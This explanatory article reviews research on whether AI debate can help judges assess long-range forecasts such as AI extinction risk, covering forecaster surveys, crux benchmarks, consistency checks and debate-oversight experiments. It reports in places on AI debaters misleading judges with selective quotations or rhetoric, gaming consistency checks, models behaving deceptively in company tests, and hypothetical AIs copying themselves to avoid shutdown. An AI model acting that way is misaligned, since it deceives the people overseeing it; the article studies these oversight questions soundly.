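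The forecasters in the survey often broke this rule at first, and the survey software prompted them to revise their answers. So the check catches real mistakes, even by people with excellent records. But it doesn't identify which number is wrong, and a debater who fails it can change whichever number weakens their case least. Researchers also run consistency tests on language models, but a model trained to debate would probably learn to give coherent numbers whether or not they were good.

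An opponent can attack even numbers that pass. One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of ordinary life by 2030, but said that this would raise the risk of extinction to 10%. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, which is half of the forecaster's total. An opponent could ask why half of the risk for the whole century should depend on a one-in-200 event before 2030.

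### The questions that scored best

The experts in the survey put the chance of extinction at 16.8% on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25%. The table shows how much of each group's uncertainty a question would resolve on average. "Alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend it to have.

| Indicator question | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
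| AI kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think cheap, extinction-level pathogens will be feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
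| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved alignment for superintelligent AI (the best question from the forecasting sites) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten questions from the forecasting sites. Among questions for 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in forty. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the interviews,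 because people on forecasting sites mostly choose questions whose answers interest them for their own sake.

The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. The question about shutting people out of ordinary life scored 3.55% mainly because of the superforecaster who gave it a 0.5% chance. For that person it would resolve 25% of the uncertainty, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept the unusual answer in the average because one person in a small sample may represent a real body of opinion. They also caution readers against giving the ratings much weight, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant.

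The experts' answers are discouraging for a judge who can't wait. Questions resolving by 2030 would settle 0.63% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. The difference was statistically significant despite the small sample. The superforecasters expected to learn little from either early or late questions, and saw little difference between them.

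Seven superforecasters then considered four of their most informative questions. For each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, they estimated the probability of that combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. Their average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four warning signs appeared, and fall to about 0.3 times that level if none did.

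Two of the seven had raised their overall forecasts since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Several months had passed, so recent events may have changed their minds, but McCaslin and colleagues think that working through the scenarios could also have raised their forecasts. If it did, the breakdown changed the forecasts it was supposed to explain, much as unpacking did in Tversky and Koehler's experiments.

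### Twenty-two people look for a crux

An indicator question may inform one person's forecast without helping to settle a disagreement between two people. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven "concerned" participants, all experts, began with a median forecast of 25% for AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, began with a median of 0.10%.

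For eight weeks, the skeptics and the concerned participants read, wrote and talked by video, looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the median forecast was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the skeptics. Many of those who had changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

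One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The skeptics mostly didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said a demonstration would shift their views. The concerned participants would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such abilities. Yet one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap in expectation, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair.

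A little arithmetic shows why near-term cruxes can disappoint. Suppose Bob puts a catastrophe at 20%, Alice puts it at 1%, and both give C a 40% chance. Bob would move to 26% if C happened and 16% if it didn't, while Alice would move to 1.6% or 0.6%. The gap is now 19 points. It would be 24.4 points after C and 15.4 without it, and the average is

0.4 × 24.4 + 0.6 × 15.4 = 19 points

This follows from the coherence rule. If two people agree on the chance of C, neither expects their own forecast to move on average, so they can't expect the gap to shrink. C narrows the gap on average only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose instead that Bob gives C a 60% chance and would move to 24% or 14%, while Alice gives it a 20% chance and would move to 3% or 0.5%. A judge who puts C at 40% would then expect a gap of

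0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 13.5 = 16.5 points

which is 2.5 points narrower than before. Alice and Bob should therefore look for near-term events on which their predictions differ. In the institute's study, the indicators for 2030 explained little of the disagreement about 2100.

### Why the arguments changed so little

The Forecasting Research Institute considered whether the two groups had failed to listen to each other, and found moderate evidence against it. Both groups had spent many hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well. However, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out the claim that opened the concerned group's own summary, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers had raised the same argument about which list of requirements to multiply.

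The groups also agreed about much of the future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. They differed much more on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

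The two groups' dates reflected different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. They were also more willing to rely on arguments with several logical steps, which the skeptics doubted were very useful for forecasting. A debate about 2100 would consist largely of such arguments, so the verdict could depend on how much the judge trusts them in general.

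The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Answering one group's question would often not change the other group's views. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability are often debated, but they were weak cruxes for both groups.

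One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. A judge could look up the answer in 2030, but it would not show whether those peers had good reasons for their conclusions.

### What the tournament's first results show

The same institute had earlier run a larger study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast both near-term events and threats to humanity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

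By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The results could have helped a judge decide whom to trust about 2100 if the people who were right about the near term had tended to agree about the distant risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

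| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Bob could use this table to argue that the experts understand AI better. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

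Alice could answer by citing the climate questions, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

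The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, though the medians still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

The correlations between people's forecasting accuracy over the first three years and their views on risk by 2100 were all close to zero. This is fairly weak evidence that no connection exists, because there were only 38 questions and many had little to do with extinction. For now, though, a judge can't use these scores to choose between the two sides' long-range forecasts.

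More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Like the question about Carlsmith, it will be easy to resolve, but people could still argue about whether Bostrom is right.

### When both sides read an indicator differently

The answer to at least one of the interview questions may already be yes. Leading AI companies have published tests in which their own models behaved deceptively, which appears to meet the third condition of the question about deception. Whoever resolves the question would still have to decide whether behaviour that testers set out to provoke counts.

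Suppose it does count. The superforecasters had given this question a 32% chance of a "yes", and on average they said a "yes" would make extinction 3.2 times as likely. That would raise their average forecast from 0.25% to 0.8%. The experts had given it a 66% chance and said a "yes" would make extinction only 1.1 times as likely, which would raise their average from 16.8% to about 18.5%. These figures are rough because they apply average ratios to average forecasts and only five experts answered. But they suggest the gap between the groups would widen by about a percentage point, even though a "yes" would surprise the superforecasters more and raise their forecast more in relative terms.

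For some questions, the two groups would change their forecasts in opposite directions. If no AI is both generally capable and aligned by 2070, the experts would raise their risk estimate by half, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have pictured a world with no advanced AI, which would be safer, while the experts may have pictured one with widespread advanced AI that nobody had managed to align. Both worlds fit the question as written, so Alice and Bob could agree on the answer and each claim that it supported their side.

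A harmful incident involving AI, or "warning shot", is just as ambiguous, because it is evidence that AI is dangerous but may also frighten governments into acting. A reader asked why the experts in the interview study thought extinction would be more likely if AI shut people out of ordinary life, when the reaction might make it less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this kind of incident to provoke much of a response. It added that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, which included many of the same people, would *lower* its estimate after a series of increasingly serious incidents that killed many people or did great damage.

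A judge could reduce such disputes by making both debaters state P(U given C) and P(U given not C) before C resolves. Bob then couldn't claim afterwards that he had expected a quiet decade all along. But Alice could give the same forecast in both cases. Her probabilities would be coherent, and neither outcome of C could count against her.

The participants in the institute's studies were trying to find informative questions, whereas a debater rewarded for winning has reason to offer only indicators that carry no risk to its case. Letting the opponent choose the indicators would help, but Alice could still deny that Bob's choice has any bearing on 2100. The judge would then have to decide how much C should change the forecast, which is a conditional judgment about the distant future. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether people make conditional forecasts accurately.

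## How well language models choose and answer sub-questions

In the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, people chose the indicator questions, and finding good ones took interviews, surveys and many hours of discussion. In an AI debate, the debaters would have to choose the sub-questions that matter and estimate their probabilities. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, but almost always with questions that resolve within months.

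### Scoring a crux by the market's reaction

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name good cruxes for questions on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. If a bet that pays $1 when an event happens costs 40 cents, the price implies about a 40% chance of the event. The price moves when news arrives, and a bigger move suggests the news mattered more.

The researchers took 293 questions that had already resolved, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and weather. For each question, they picked a random 30-day period and gave eight models up to ten news articles from before it began. Each model proposed one crux, a yes-or-no question that should resolve within the 30 days. Another model then searched the news for the answer and when it became known. People who checked a sample of the cruxes agreed with this model on 92.6% of them. A crux's score is the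 divergence, in bits, between the market's average price in the 24 hours before the answer became known and its average in the 24 hours after. A crux with no clear answer scored zero. McCaslin and colleagues used the same divergence, but applied it to forecasters' guesses about how far an answer would move them instead of to actual market movements.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. An hour chosen at random from the same 30 days averaged 0.007 bits, and the hour with the largest move, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.129. If every market had started at 50%, these averages would correspond to moves to about 57%, 55% and 71%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing, but the other five models' scores were too close to random timing to distinguish from it. Some of the largest moves may have come from surprises or noise, so the hindsight figure isn't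 a fair target. Scores had a correlation of 0.90 with general capability across the eight models, so newer models may do better.

Small differences in wording had large effects on scores. One question was whether the Louvre would get back any of its stolen jewels by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market price moved sharply when police arrested two suspects, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, after the market had reacted, and the second scored 0.002. A few days would make no difference in a debate about 2050, so the benchmark partly rewards timing that a debater wouldn't need. It also credits a crux for price changes caused by unrelated news that arrived at the same time.

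Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes were useful by giving three other models each crux with its eventual answer and asking them to forecast the main question. With cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only modestly, although its benchmark score was nearly as high as Opus's. Many of GPT-5.4's highest-scoring cruxes were about announcements or statements of intent rather than actions.

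Statements of intent can be weak evidence. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, built a set of 1,499 questions and noticed that large institutions almost never carried out their stated intentions within three months. A judge in the tunnel debate could easily confirm that a government had announced a treaty and might then give the announcement too much weight.

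### Cruxes that models name in advance

A debater also needs to know which sub-questions its own forecast depends on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested this by having models forecast the same event several times. They define a crux as a sub-question on which those forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They extracted cruxes in three ways:

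- In advance: a model predicts what the forecasts will disagree about, without seeing any of them.
- From one forecast: a model reads a single finished forecast and picks out its cruxes.
- From many forecasts: a model compares the finished forecasts two at a time and lists the factual questions on which each pair differs.

The forecasts covered 59 games in a US college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts per game, and 15 Metaculus events, with about 30 per event. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive, but one actual disagreement was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

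To compare two lists, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes from each, grouped those that meant the same thing, and calculated the share of groups with cruxes from both lists. For a baseline, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from and recalculated the share. They needed this baseline because many cruxes have no paraphrase and form a group of one, which can't contain both labels. The table compares the list from many forecasts with the lists from the two methods that use less compute.

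| Cruxes | Groups shared with the list from many forecasts | Groups shared after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance fell below the shuffled baseline in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. Shuffling the labels would have made little difference if both lists had covered the same topics, so the gap shows that the lists were mostly about different things, not that the models could have done better by guessing. Asking for more specific cruxes didn't help, as the share in basketball stayed at about 17%.

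A debater who has to list its sub-claims before arguing may therefore list plausible ones that have little to do with why its forecasts vary. A judge who can make only a few checks could waste them on these claims. Forecasting many times and comparing the results would give a better list, but perhaps a long one. Nine forecasts of a basketball game produced a median of 28 distinct cruxes, and the number was still rising. Comparing the arguments of two opposing debaters might reveal cruxes in a similar way, but this experiment had no opponents.

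The study doesn't support a stronger conclusion, for several reasons. The main basketball runs used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Three open-weight models gave results in the same direction, but Reber and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2026. On Metaculus, the model that named cruxes in advance saw only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches. In basketball, each forecast used one of three reports on each team, so some disagreements may reflect which report the model read. The count also treats every crux equally, and the missed ones may be those that would hardly have changed the forecast. Finally, short-range forecasts often depend on details in recent news. Forecasts for 2050 might instead differ because of broad assumptions, which could be easier to name in advance.

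Even a comparison of many forecasts misses any mistake that they all share. If a model puts the probability of every step in a chain five percentage points too low each time, its forecasts agree and the comparison finds no crux. Two debaters that are copies of that model could make the same mistake.

### Whether sub-questions improve a model's forecasts

Decomposition helped people estimate very uncertain quantities, but there is little direct evidence that it helps them estimate probabilities. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested decomposition and many other techniques on models. In the basic prompt, the researchers asked for a probability and specified the answer format. They tested 37 variations of this prompt on four models from 2024, using 100 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions. In a second round, they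 tried longer prompts and added two models trained to reason before answering.

The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. The table gives the change in score relative to the basic prompt, so a negative number is an improvement.

| What the prompt asked for | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
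| How many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 | No |
| A base rate first, then adjustments | −0.011 | No |
| A simulated debate | −0.003 | No |
| The event broken into parts | +0.007 | No |
| A Fermi estimate | +0.008 | No |
| Odds conditional on related statements | +0.023 | Yes |
| Bayesian reasoning, from a starting probability to an updated one | +0.030 | Yes |

The first two prompts did produce significant gains in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and between models. No prompt with instructions to break down the event produced a clear gain.

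The conditional-odds prompt, which a superforecaster wrote, comes closest to what a debater would do. The model lists two or three related statements and gives the odds of the main event if each one is true. The prompt doesn't require it to estimate how likely the statements are, or the odds of the main event if they are false, so the model can't check that its conditional forecasts average back to its original one. That may be part of why the prompt did badly. The Bayesian prompt may have failed because it made the models more confident without giving them new information. Its forecasts were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the basic prompt.

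niplav's small test found a large gain from multiplying conditional steps, but this study's basic prompt, unlike niplav's, left the models free to reason.

Bosse and colleagues had more success when they let models research the sub-questions. For each of 500 questions, a model wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 searched the web and forecast each one. Gemini 3 Pro then read all of this and the ordinary research on the main question before giving its probability. Its Brier score was 0.132 with the sub-questions and 0.141 without them.

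The paper calls this improvement significant, but the version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of random resamples, just short of the usual 95% threshold. That version also drew on more research, done two days after the research on the main questions. A fairer comparison would use the same amount of extra research, done on the same day, to look for evidence about the main question.

The researchers split the Brier score into parts, which helps show what improved. The first part, calibration error, measures how far stated probabilities are from how often events happen. If events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, the error is zero. This error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The second part, refinement, measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, and higher is better. It fell slightly, from 0.091 to 0.083. The sub-questions therefore seem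 to have corrected the model's confidence without making it better at telling which events would happen.

This system also had no rule for combining the sub-forecasts. Gemini 3 Pro could use them in any way, so a judge who read them all still couldn't calculate the final probability from them.

### Checking whether probabilities fit together

A judge can test a model's probabilities against one another long before any event resolves. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models related questions separately and measured the conflict between their answers as the profit a bettor could guarantee from them. For example, if a model gives the Democratic and Republican candidates a 60% chance each, the bettor could sell two bets at 60 cents, one paying $1 if the Democrat wins and the other paying $1 if the Republican wins. The bettor would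 collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

The researchers tested ten rules on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model wrote from news articles. All the questions had resolved, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's consistency with its accuracy. In the table, a correlation near 1 means forecasters with larger conflicts also had worse Brier scores.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions |
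|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| One conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks apply the chain rule that Alice used for the tunnel. To run one, the judge would ask her separately for the probability of a treaty, of digging given a treaty, and of both happening. If she said 50%, 40% and 30%, she would fail, because the first two multiply to 20%.

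The conditional checks may have better results because they are harder to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and expected-evidence checks. But this forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

The correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. A model's error rate on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, also correlated with its Brier score, at 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The conditional checks correlated more strongly, though perhaps partly by chance. They indicate which forecasters are more accurate, not which of their forecasts are right, so a judge could use them to choose between two different models, but they would be less help with two copies of the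 same one.

Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. They hope the link with accuracy will hold for longer horizons, but nobody can test that until the questions resolve.

### Consistent and wrong

Consistency tests don't catch accumulated error, because probabilities can be consistent with each other and still all be wrong. In the earlier ten-step example, the debater who says 0.75 at every step and one who says the correct 0.80 both pass every conditional check, as long as they multiply correctly.

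Removing an inconsistency can also make a correct forecast worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that estimates a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least 5%. These estimates are inconsistent because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Changing both to 45% removes the inconsistency, but if the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, it also makes the first estimate wrong.

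Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies for conflicting forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web. It answered 1,587 ForecastBench questions, along with related questions that another model wrote. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but its answers typically missed that total by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). The table shows how each remedy changed the Brier score and the conflicts among outcomes of which exactly one must happen.

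| Remedy | Change in Brier score | Change in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| An untrained language model reconciles the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| The smallest numerical change that makes them consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| The average of ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| A trained model reads the forecasts and their reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The untrained model removed every conflict and made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate method left some conflicts in place, and its gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7% when the researchers removed the written reasoning. This is mildly encouraging for debate, where the judge sees arguments as well as numbers. But the trained model had learned from questions whose outcomes were known, and it is unclear whether its skill would carry over to forecasts for 2050. Paleka and colleagues had earlier tried to improve a weaker model by adjusting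 its answers to fit some of the rules. The model became more consistent on those rules, but neither its consistency on the others nor its accuracy reliably improved.

How the judge asks the questions probably matters too. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models were very consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event. GPT-5.1's conflicts arose when it answered related questions separately. A debater who sees all the questions together can adjust the numbers until they fit, so a judge would learn more by putting each question to a separate copy of the debater that can't see the other copies' answers. Paleka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could choose the checks it expects a model to fail, and in a debate Bob could choose them for Alice.

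### Comparisons with skilled human forecasters

Yuan and colleagues describe forecasting systems built on language models as "competitive with expert human forecasters", but they didn't compare their own system with people. People did better in earlier comparisons. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Brier scores from 2024 of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 to 0.136 for the leading models. Metaculus titled its results for the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". Models have improved a lot since then, so these results are weak evidence about how the best systems of late 2026 would compare.

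More recent scores don't show whether people are still well ahead of models. The trained system of Yuan and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.138 on ForecastBench questions from mid-2026. The superforecasters scored 0.096, but they answered different questions, and Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are. If a debater cited the two scores to argue that people are well ahead, a judge could confirm both numbers without checking whether the questions were equally hard.

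On the same CruxBench questions, the market's median price scored 0.116 and the best of the eight models scored 0.195. The comparison is unfair to the models because they had at most ten articles and no web search, while the median price may reflect news that arrived after they answered.

Even if the models clearly won, the result would apply only to events weeks or months away. Today's language models are too new to have a forecasting record like the 25-year one that Tetlock and colleagues studied.

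## Debates in which the judge can check only quotations

Most debate experiments use questions whose answers the researchers already know, so that they can score the judge. In the experiments most like forecasting, the debaters argue by quoting from a document that the judge can't read. The judge can rely on the quotations but has to decide what they prove. Similarly, the judge in the tunnel debate can confirm that the study agreement exists but doesn't know whether it will lead to a treaty.

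### A story the judge hasn't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind with 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team. In each debate, two people read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge saw both answers but not the story. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotations from the story. The software highlighted the quotations, so the judge knew they were exact.

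After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who reached 80% on the right answer after continuing twice would score −0.42, while one who said 50% and stopped at once would score −1.

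For comparison, judges also questioned a single adviser, a setup called consultancy, in which the adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and it was poor at defending wrong answers. When it was a dishonest adviser, judges still picked the right answer 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the dishonest adviser was a person.

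In the human debates, the judge saw 3.5% of the story on average. Advisers working alone showed their judges 5.8%, yet those judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story can't refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations.

The judges were less good at estimating how likely they were to be right. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. The scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, since 99% confidence in the wrong answer scores −6.6 or worse. The average score in the human debates was −0.89, only a little better than the −1 a judge would get by saying 50% and stopping at once. Someone judging a forecast has to produce a probability, so their 84% accuracy overstates how well prepared these judges were for that task.

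GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later experiments with hidden texts have been more favourable to AI debaters. The literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that debates between stronger models helped weaker AI judges in this setting. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate didn't consistently improve on letting the judge answer alone unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing the judge parts of a text that contains the answer.

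### How true quotations support a false answer

Verifying a quotation shows that the words are in the text, not that they answer the question. In one debate in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the experiment about fictional countries, the question was whether a blockade had left one state economically stronger or weaker relative to its rival. It was stronger, because it had learned to smelt iron and by the sixth year was producing more iron than it had ever produced bronze, while the rival had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The case for the wrong answer was that, in the same events, the state had lost its supply of tin and rushed into an expensive new technology. A judge could confirm both points and still reach the wrong verdict, because the answer depends on how the gains compare with the harms.

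The obvious defence against selective quotation is an opponent who quotes what the first debater left out. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in their debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before anyone could reply. Some verdicts had several causes, and there were only about 25 wrong verdicts in the debates. Michael and colleagues expect honest debaters to make fewer such mistakes as they get more skilled, but they acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too.

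The same defence works for base rates. Suppose Alice took her 30 rail tunnels from a published list of 45, and 12 of the 15 she left out also opened within thirteen years. Her rate of 12 in 30, or 40%, is correct for the tunnels she chose. Bob can show the judge the other 15, which raises the rate to 24 in 45, or 53%.

It is harder to check what a text leaves out. In the fictional-country experiment, a judge asked whether a state had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text confirmed the payment but didn't mention whether there had been a dispute, and the answering model wrongly replied "no". A similar mistake is easy to make with a forecast. If neither government's budget mentions digging, the governments may have rejected the tunnel or not yet reached that decision.

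### Judges who already have an opinion

People are more likely to have strong feelings about the future than about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued for three rounds that the claim was true, and another argued that it was false. Both cited sources that the researchers had supplied, and the judge could question both copies. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

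| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges with mainstream views did clearly better with debate than with a single adviser, but for skeptical judges the difference could be due to chance. When a judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued against it, the judge ended with the right answer only 49.3% of the time.

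The judges' final probabilities had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering 50% to everything would score 0.25, so the probabilities were of little use even after debate, although 70% of the verdicts were right. Rahman and colleagues also excluded claims whose truth depends heavily on when someone asks, which is sensible in a test of fact-checking but removes the claims most like forecasts.

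*Humans Correct Their Judgments*, published this October, covers less familiar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and no hidden document to quote. The 507 human judges took part in five experiments, and about half of them started with a false belief about the topic. In the main comparison, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not improve it (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

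Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise could easily be chance. Transfer matters for forecasts because a debate covers only a few of the sub-claims, and the judge has to draw some conclusion about the rest.

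Results for AI judges varied by model. In one set-up, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the judge would usually be an AI model.

### Rhetoric that adds no false facts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the debaters were told to use only facts from a detective story, although one of them had to accuse an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one of 68 debates about four stories. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique: anchoring the judge on an early point, reasoning fallaciously, using jargon or writing at greater length.

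These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The researchers had kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, which probably made the effect larger. Training debaters against a judge would similarly select for whatever sways that judge.

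Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The truthful side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap. Overall, the judges did little better than guessing, even though the debaters were supposed to stick to the facts.

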